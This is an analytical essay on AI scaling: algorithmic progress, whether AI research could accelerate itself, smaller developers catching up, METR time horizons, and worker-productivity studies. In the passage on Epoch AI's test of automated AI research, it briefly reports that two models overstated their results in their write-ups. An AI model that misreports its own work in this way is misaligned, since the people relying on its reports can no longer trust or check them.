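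*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers how much measured algorithmic progress overstates the gain at constant compute. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the effect is real but small, and uses made-up numbers to show why. A company trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so its methods seem to have improved 3.3-fold. Part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove that part, the company can train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget, then calculate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the true gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

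On a logarithmic scale, that correction removes about a quarter of the measured progress. The correction is small because the company compares each model with the one just before it. By 2025, the company's methods already included the Transformer, so any extra benefit the Transformer gains from a larger run counts as ordinary scaling. Gundlach's team measured everything against the LSTM, which makes ten years of growth in compute look like better methods. The team also estimates that the Transformer's saving was already about 77-fold at 2017's compute levels. This supports Davidson's argument, because it means most of the Transformer's advantage was available straight away. Davidson doesn't have real company data, though, and he asks developers to publish it.

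### What more researchers buy

Economists have found that research itself has diminishing returns. Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Steady productivity growth has required more and more research effort, because the easier discoveries come first.

AI seems to follow the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of the leading labs has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Over the same years, methods improved at a roughly steady rate of threefold a year. So developers have had to triple their research effort each year to keep up the same rate of improvement.

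Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. But new researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and only about 10% to final training runs.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

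speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In a model whose exponents for researchers and compute are guesses, doubling the researchers alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Two economists tried to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. If labour can't replace compute at all, new researchers would have to wait for chips, so adding them wouldn't speed up progress.

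Hiring also speeds up progress only temporarily if ideas keep getting harder to find. The figures above suggest that each doubling of efficiency takes twice the effort of the last. If so, a company that doubles its researchers will speed up at first, then return to its old pace once it is about 1.46 times more efficient than it would otherwise have been. At threefold progress a year, that is a lead of about four months, which can be valuable in a race between companies. But to make up for diminishing returns, hiring would have to continue at an ever-larger scale, and the number of people who can do the work is limited.

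### When AI research would speed itself up

AI agents could remove the shortage of people. Better methods produce a more capable model, the model helps researchers find still better methods, and so on. People usually call this recursive self-improvement. It doesn't automatically lead to runaway progress, because the next improvement is also harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute. It requires

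(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. With both growing threefold a year, the return is 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points of capability on Epoch AI's index, which is equivalent to 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of e (about 2.72). The acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

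Suppose methods have just doubled in efficiency over six months, adding 4.5 points, and the next doubling takes twice as much research effort. If no people or chips are added, the time each doubling takes depends on how much the better model helps:

| Gain in research effort per point | Research effort after 4.5 more points | Successive doublings take (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5 times | 6, 8, 11, 15 |
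| 16.6% (the threshold, compounded) | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 25% | 2.7 times | 6, 4.4, 3.2, 2.4 |

The 9% case is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for recent years. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said a later model made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The engineers probably overstated their gain, and coding is only part of research, but the gain per point has probably been rising, since agents have recently become much more useful.

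The answer depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the return to research falls to about 0.68 and the threshold rises to 23%. If it grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the threshold drops to about 7%, and AI research would already be sustaining its own acceleration. However, OpenAI's spending on AI for research has recently risen very fast, so research effort is growing more than threefold a year, which pushes the threshold back up.

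### Is the loop strong enough?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam links to Cunningham's model, but Cunningham's own figures of 9% and 15% imply that less than a doubling would be enough. If Naam kept the model's other values, his estimate would mean that AI has raised research effort only 1.3- to 1.6-fold since early 2025, rather than fourfold. It's not unreasonable to doubt the fourfold figure, since it comes from a survey in which engineers rated their own productivity.

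The main evidence against Naam came a few weeks later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Growth in training compute could not explain the speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

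Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, takes the report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

But a doubling of speed does not show that the speed will keep rising. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, progress is about 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. That works out to roughly 4% for each of the 16 points since early 2025, about a quarter of the threshold. The estimate is crude, and METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, so AI's contribution is probably concentrated in the most recent models, which would make the current gain per point higher. Even so, METR's headline finding and Naam's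 estimate are closer than the two sides suggest.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Epoch AI's public index still shows no acceleration, and outsiders can't see most of METR's evidence.

Tadepalli disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, he argues, a sensible company also doubles its research compute so that it can test the extra ideas. By the formula above, progress then becomes twice as fast, whereas the gain in labour alone would have made it only 1.46 times as fast. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR found that growth in *training* compute didn't cause the speed-up, but Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments.

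Optimists reply that AI research suits AI unusually well. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, points out that models went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous open problems in a few years, because in mathematics they can train on tasks with checkable answers. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes Patel's argument that AI research has the same property. A new training method either lowers the loss or doesn't. But checking a proof takes almost no compute, while checking a training method can take a large run, especially if the method's effect depends on scale.

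### What agents can do in a laboratory

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress would probably be slower than the growth in code and experiments might suggest.

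Its follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. At a 23% success rate, delegating the task and redoing it if the agent fails takes 2.8 hours on average, which saves little time. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, so the researcher works 1.4 times as fast, which is a useful gain but still far less than fourfold.

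Success also varies a lot with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves models to users. The failures on inference code count against the argument from checkable answers, because it is fairly easy to test whether such code works and runs faster. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the 46% doesn't mean that agents could do nearly half of all research.

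This help is also expensive. OpenAI put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day year, and the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. Agents are starting to cost as much as people, and they use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

Research without a well-defined task is much harder for AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026 by Epoch AI's David Owen and Lynette Bye, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, so someone has to check the work. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are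 weaker evidence that models can invent one.

This is one trial of one method, and the models have improved since, but together with OpenAI's figures it suggests that agents currently speed up the parts of research that people can specify in advance. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of help to produce "growth spurts". If two parts of a training run each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%, a gain of about 1.8-fold. Making it infinitely efficient gives only a twofold gain. The acceleration then stops unless the models learn to improve the other part too.

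## Why do some measures of progress flatten while others keep rising?

Better methods and more compute both reduce a model's errors, but how large the improvement looks depends on the measure. Scores on many older tests have almost stopped rising because models already answer nearly every question correctly, but the length of the software tasks that models can finish has been doubling every few months. People cite the flat scores as evidence that scaling no longer produces large gains and the doubling as evidence that it does, though the same models can show both trends.

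Test scores cannot exceed 100%, while task length has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Once the agent succeeds 99.9% of the time, a better model barely helps this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest project the agent can manage, so every improvement is useful.

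### How a small budget catches up

The argument began with Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, an MIT paper that compares two developers who both start with $1,000 to spend on training. One, the leader, multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, while the other never spends more than $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year), so even the small developer's effective compute grows about fourfold a year. Their version of Hoffmann's curve gives these losses:

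| Years since the start | Leader's budget | Reducible loss, $1,000 model | Reducible loss, leader | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

The gap peaks after about three years and then shrinks, because the leader has little loss left to remove while the small developer is still making large gains. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that money alone may not give a company a lasting advantage. But the ratio in the last column keeps growing, so the leader is still pulling away if progress is measured by the number of mistakes.

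The gap is less negligible than it looks. By the paper's calculation, an ideal judge would need only about 13 tokens of text at the gap's peak to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. After 15 years, the judge would still need only about 80 tokens, or a short paragraph. A human reader would need far more text, but the models would not be interchangeable.

Users who run a model without training it catch up to the best models faster. If the cost of running models falls tenfold, the same money can run a model with ten times the parameters, which took about 100 times the compute to train. In data Gundlach and colleagues collected in 2025, models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens closed much of their gap to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by size instead of price, the gap stayed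 the same or widened, and they call that evidence inconclusive.

Fogelson's team, which includes all three of those researchers, turned the argument into a theorem. Let P(C) be a model's performance at effective compute C, and assume that P rises smoothly and never falls. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor b each year and the small developer's by a smaller factor a, which must still be above 1. If P has a ceiling, then

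P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

Both developers approach the same ceiling, so the gap between them shrinks towards zero. The paper calls measures on which the gap vanishes "meek" and all others "mighty".

The theorem assumes that the small developer keeps benefiting from better hardware and methods. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, a falls and catching up takes longer, though it still happens as long as a stays above 1. The theorem also doesn't say how long "eventually" is. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the wait with a stylised projection based on a time horizon that doubles every seven months. (A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.) Their formulas give:

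| Date | Leader's time horizon | Small developer's time horizon | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Small developer's success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 6 hours | 1 hour | 83% | 49% |
| Early 2031 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| Early 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

These figures illustrate a pattern and aren't forecasts. The best models of late 2026 are already well beyond the six hours in the table. A customer with one-hour tasks could switch to the cheap model in the early 2030s and hardly notice, while a customer with year-long projects would need the leader's model more than ever.

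### When an unbounded measure lets the small developer catch up

Having no ceiling isn't quite enough to make a lead permanent, because a measure can rise forever and still rise extremely slowly. For unbounded measures that grow smoothly, Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap closes if and only if

P(C) / log log C → 0

In other words, performance must grow more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. With base-10 logarithms, log log C is about 1.4 for a run of 10^25 operations and reaches 2 only at 10^100. So any unbounded measure on which people notice steady progress almost certainly favours the bigger spender.

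A measure that rises with log C, as Altman says intelligence does, is well above that threshold, so the leader's advantage grows by the same number of points each year. Epoch AI's capability index also rises roughly with log C, which helps explain why it climbs in a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially. The two charts show the same progress if each point on the index multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

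An unbounded measure can still flatten as one input grows. Fogelson and colleagues cite Ord's finding that time horizons show sharply diminishing returns to inference compute, and work on board games in which players' ratings stopped rising as they used more compute per move. So even when a measure's definition sets no upper limit, more spending may not raise it.

### From errors per step to length of task

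Fogelson and colleagues link bounded and unbounded measures through their simplified task, in which the model must get every step right. If it makes independent errors on a fraction e of n steps, it completes the task with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate q and solving for n gives the longest task it can finish at that rate:

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − e)

For small e, this is close to −ln(q)/e, so a model with a tenth of the errors can finish tasks about ten times as long. At a 50% success rate:

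| Error per step | Success on a one-step test | Success on a 100-step task | Steps it can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

On a one-step test, both models look nearly perfect.

If the error per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, the formula implies that halving the error takes about 90 times the effective compute, and cutting it tenfold takes about 3 million times. By comparison, METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with much longer tasks. According to a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, and recent models such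 as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

| | Time to double the horizon | Time to multiply it by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, if effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year | 21 months | 5.7 years |
| METR's trend, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| METR's trend, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1 year |

Time horizons are growing about three to six times as fast as the formula predicts. Even if methods improved tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the literature, the formula would give a doubling time of 14 months, which is still too slow. New chips can't explain the gap either, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles only every nine months.

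### What the gap implies

The most likely explanation is that models get better at long tasks in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. The formula leaves out a model's ability to fix its own mistakes. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693 even if it predicts text no better. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards this kind of self-correction.

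METR's data show that real work doesn't fit the assumption of independent errors. If every step carried the same risk of error, a model's 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but METR found a ratio of about five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model's horizon grows partly because it learns to do kinds of tasks it used to fail every time.

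Part of the growth in METR's time horizons may come from how METR converts human time into difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests that some of the earlier growth took less improvement in the models than it seemed to. It can't explain the recent pace, because models passed that easy range some time ago and time horizons are now doubling faster.

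Given this gap, fast-growing time horizons mostly show that developers have found ways other than scaling pretraining to make models better at long tasks. They are not evidence that returns to pretraining compute have improved. The other methods could also stop producing gains. METR fits an exponential trend because its data show no slowdown, but it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. If reinforcement learning is the main cause of the growth in time horizons, Ord's argument implies that this growth should slow once reinforcement learning becomes expensive to scale. It had not slowed as of November 2026.

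Growth is also strongest where software can check the work. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR staff found none of the model-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

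### An unbounded measure still needs a finite test

METR estimates a model's time horizon by testing it on a set of tasks of limited length, so the estimate becomes very uncertain when a model solves nearly all of them. Ajeya Cotra describes this happening to Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had. Of the 31 tasks in that set that take a person eight hours or more, only five had measured human times, and METR had estimated the others.

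The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more reliable than the horizon itself. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest human testers, which would bias the growth rate.

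### Two forecasts of a ceiling

Hemant Shukla's *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to MMLU-Pro scores against training compute. The curve levels off near 95%, and Shukla concludes that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points. By the paper's figures, the gain per tenfold increase is about 12 points at 10^25 operations, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27, so "one or two" applies between 10^26 and 10^27.

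Shukla is right about the test, since a developer who only wanted a higher MMLU-Pro score would be foolish to pay for ten times the compute. But the ceiling comes from the choice of an S-shaped curve, which levels off regardless of the data. Shukla took the agreement of several other S-shaped curves as a sign that the result was robust, but they all level off too. The fit also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, which in Hoffmann's formula is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.154, so the curve probably flattens too early.

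The larger mistake is to treat 90% on MMLU-Pro as equivalent to artificial general intelligence. Shukla's curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 operations, half of what GPT-4 used, so by that standard GPT-4 should have been artificial general intelligence in 2023.

Shukla also estimates that going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute, and presents this as a poor return, but it halves the errors. If the questions were steps in a longer task, the model would have a 50% chance of getting about 13.5 steps right in a row, up from 6.6. On Hoffmann's curve, the same halving takes 90 times the compute, so Shukla's wall is a good return when measured on an unbounded scale. The paper's advice that the next generation would be only "marginally better" has not held up well either. Opus 4.5, the leader on METR's chart when Shukla wrote, had a horizon of about five hours, and within a year the best models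 could do about a week's work. Not all of that gain came from scale, though, and Shukla did expect progress from better training after pretraining and from longer reasoning.

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), did something similar with programming. OpenAI had published the success rates of its GPT models on 23 problems of one difficulty level, and Andrew Lohn converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train:

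| Training cost | Share of attempts that succeed | Problems solved in a row half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 1.6 |
| $100 million | 74% | 2.3 |
| $1 billion | about 80% | 3.1 |
| $1 trillion | 91% | 7.3 |

The last column applies the step formula to Lohn's figures. Unlike Shukla's, Lohn's returns still diminish steeply under the new measure, because spending 10,000 times as much makes the run of solved problems only about three times as long. With Hoffmann's exponent, it would be about four times as long. So Lohn's extrapolation is a fair account of what more compute alone can achieve with 2023 methods.

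A trillion dollars could achieve more than 91%, as Lohn recognized, because scale isn't the only way to raise the score. When the report came out, a team had already set a record of 94.4% on the full test by using GPT-4 more cleverly. On the same trend, reaching that score by scale alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The report also warned that a small improvement might unlock a valuable or risky ability, as the step formula predicts for long tasks.

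Lohn's most useful evidence is how often people download small models. In July 2023, the two most popular language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had 110 million and 561 million parameters, and users downloaded each more than 40 million times a month. The smallest version of Meta's LLaMA got 25 times as many downloads as the largest, though both were free. Small models are also cheaper and easier to run, and the best models weren't on the site at all, so the figures are weak evidence about users who need top performance. But they do show that for many uses, there is a limit to how much value a model can provide, and an old, small model already comes close to it.

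### When only the lead matters

Some customers and competitors care only whether a model is better than a rival's. Fogelson and colleagues call this kind of value positional, and their example is a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. Even if the test has a maximum score and the gap between models shrinks every year, the whole contract still goes to the leading model. Their theorems don't cover this case because they describe one model's performance at a time, while a positional reward depends on how models compare.

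The better model doesn't always win, because test scores vary by chance. If the contract depends on a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a 0.9% error rate will beat one with a 1% error rate only about six times in ten, counting a tie as half a win. A model with a 0.1% error rate will beat the same rival almost every time, although their accuracy differs by only 0.9 percentage points. A developer that wants to win reliably therefore has to keep its error rate well below its rival's, and the growing ratio in Gundlach's table suggests that heavy spending can do that.

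Games show how one ability can produce all three kinds of value. A common rating method gives each player a strength, and a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Suppose a human champion has a strength of 1, a chess program on a phone 1,000, and a program on a large computer 10,000. Both programs beat the champion at least 99.9% of the time, so the phone is enough for anyone who only wants to do that. But the program on the large computer beats the one on the phone about 91% of the time. Strength has no upper limit in this formula, though in practice returns fall as programs approach perfect play and draws become common.

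Gundlach and colleagues make an exception to their argument for such contests, because an opponent will look for exactly the situations a weaker model handles badly. Military rivalry and cyber-attacks may work this way. If so, restrictions on a rival's chips could matter for much longer than they would for a capability with a ceiling. It is often hard to tell in advance whether a capability's value has a ceiling or depends on staying ahead of an opponent. For example, finding a known software flaw is close to a pass-or-fail task that a cheap model will eventually manage, but when an attacker is racing to find a flaw before the defender does, the better model keeps its value however good both become.

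## Do better models make workers and firms more productive?

Most firms buy AI to get ordinary work done faster or better, and test scores don't measure how much it helps. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Ali Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers models of different strengths and compared their work. The stronger models did much better work on their own, but the people who used them did not do much better work than those who used weaker models.

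### Merali's trial

Merali, an economist at Yale, turned away about 90% of applicants. Those accepted earned over $40,000 a year, had worked in their field for at least a year and passed skills checks. About two-thirds of them received one of 13 language models, and the rest worked without AI. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. One manager, for example, had to correct a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Acceptable work paid $15, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the pay.

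People worked faster with newer models, and perhaps with bigger ones. The ranges below follow from Merali's standard errors:

| Change in the model | Change in time per task | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Released a year later | −8% | −15% to −0.5% |
| Ten times the training compute | −6% | −16% to +6% |

The compute estimate is statistically weak (p ≈ 0.31). If compute made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong about three times in ten. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better methods, but that split comes from subtracting the weak compute estimate from the stronger estimate of the total yearly gain.

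The yearly figure of 8% may also include the benefit of having any AI at all, rather than a newer model. This is because Merali counted the people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The compute estimate leaves these people out, so it avoids this problem.

A 6% time saving is a small return on ten times the compute, but it could still be worth a lot of money. If a million professionals who each earn $40,000 a year saved 6% of their working time, that time would be worth $2.4 billion a year.

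### Better models, same quality

On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali also had the models answer alone. The graders' averages were:

| Who did the work | Grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with a model, weak or strong | about 4.3 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the models' own grades by about half a point. For people using the models, the estimated change was −0.03 points, with a 95% range extending up to about +0.27. People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

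Merali concludes that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than what they could write themselves. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because handing in a strong model's draft unchanged would have been quicker and would often have earned the bonus. Some participants may have feared being caught using AI, since Merali didn't pay for work graded 0 or 1, and signs of "bot usage" were a common reason for those grades. Others may not have recognised that the draft was better than their own version.

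The trial tested chat tools that could exchange only text with participants and had little access to other software. On tasks that required several steps in other programs, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI raised earnings by $0.34 a minute, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. Agents can now do many of those steps themselves, so the trial probably understates how much AI can help with such tasks.

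### When the model does the whole job

When an agent does a whole job alone, no person can worsen its work or correct it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents succeed under these conditions, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent received the original brief and files, and three evaluators decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

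In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of about $144,000 in total, or 1.2%, so it mostly completed the cheaper ones. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 36%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents did best at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

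By November 2026 the best score on the index was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, and Fable 5.1, the previous version, scored 17.9%. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, so a model that completes 41.3% of its projects could not necessarily do 41.3% of all remote work. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from more compute.

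The value of delegating a job rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Suppose a client gives an agent an 11.5-hour project, spends an hour checking the result, and has a person redo the project if it fails:

| Agent's success rate | Average human hours per project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.2 | 0.9 |
| 20.8% | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| 41.3% | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 5.3 |

Delegating saves time only when the agent succeeds on more than about 9% of projects. An improvement from 1% to 2.5% would therefore save this client no time, but an improvement from 41% to 90% would more than triple the speed-up. In practice, clients can do better by delegating only the kinds of project that agents usually get right.

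An hour may be too little time to check the work. The index's evaluators needed only 11 minutes on average, but they could compare the agent's work with a finished professional version, which a real client doesn't have. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who found an invalid calculation in an AI agent's code, though the code had passed its numerical tests.

### The bottleneck formula

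Checking is one of many parts of a job that AI may not speed up. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does three hours of a ten-hour job ten times as fast, those three hours shrink to 18 minutes and the whole job takes 7.3 hours, a speed-up of about 1.37 times. Even if AI did that part instantly, the other seven hours would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.43 times.

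| Share of the job AI speeds up | That share done 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 |

A better model can do the same part of the job faster or take over more of the job. When AI covers 30% of the work, going from 10 to 100 times as fast adds only 4% to the overall speed. Widening its share from 30% to 50%, while it stays 10 times as fast, adds a third to the overall speed. This helps explain why a large improvement on a test can make little difference at work if the test covers something the previous model already did quickly.

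Philipp Dubach (2026), who writes a blog on technology and finance, estimates that writing code makes up 25% to 35% of software development. By the formula, doubling coding speed makes the whole process 14% to 21% faster.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they often do more of whatever has become cheap. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a more general version:

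U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the gain in a researcher's total output, β is coding's share of the work before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. At σ = 0, extra code can't substitute at all, which gives the bottleneck formula.

Kwa applied this to Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose coding had taken half their time. With σ = 0, code output could at most have doubled, so the eightfold rise implies that staff shifted towards work that uses more code. For σ between 0.5 and 2, total output rises by a factor of 2.7 to 2.9. Others at METR (2026) disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and some of the extra code may be less useful than the old. But the example illustrates how an eightfold rise in one kind of output can mean less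 than a threefold rise in the total.

### From 0.7% to 20%

The same problem affects forecasts for the whole economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Merali adapted the method and got about 20%. Both estimates multiply the same four inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Merali |
|---|---|---|
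| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 100% |
| Average gain on each task | 27% | 175% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| Product | 0.7% | 19.9% |

Acemoglu's 27% comes from early studies of call-centre and writing work. Merali starts from the trial's 81% gain and assumes that task times keep falling 8% a year for five years, the midpoint of the decade. That makes workers 1.81/0.92^5 = 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175%. Merali also assumes that models cost so little to run, compared with wages, that firms would automate every task AI could affect.

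The 81% figure overstates the time saved. It divides the rise in pay per minute by an adjusted baseline of $0.69, but the people without AI earned $0.98 a minute on average. Against that average, the unadjusted gain is 50%. Pay per minute also gives a lot of weight to very fast workers. If two people take 10 and 50 minutes over a $15 task, they average $0.90 a minute, while two who take 30 minutes each average $0.50, although both pairs work for an hour. Average time per task in the trial fell by about 6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

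Multiplying by 175% also treats the speedup as a cost saving of more than 100%, which is impossible. Work done 2.75 times as fast takes 64% less time. The affected labour makes up about 11% of the economy's costs (0.199 × 0.57), so the bottleneck formula gives a gain of 7.8%. Even infinitely fast AI would raise the gain to only 13%.

Kwa's formula gives Merali's 20% if σ = 2. Customers would then have to buy so much more of the work as it got cheaper that its share of spending rose from 11% to 26%. That is possible, but Merali's calculation assumes that the economy's mix of tasks stays the same.

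With the 50% gain and the bottleneck formula, Merali's estimate falls to about 7%. If firms also automate only 23% of the tasks, it falls to 1.5%, about twice Acemoglu's figure. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how many tasks firms will find worth automating. Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision, and it is probably too low for language models because they have become cheaper so quickly.

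### Controlled studies of programmers

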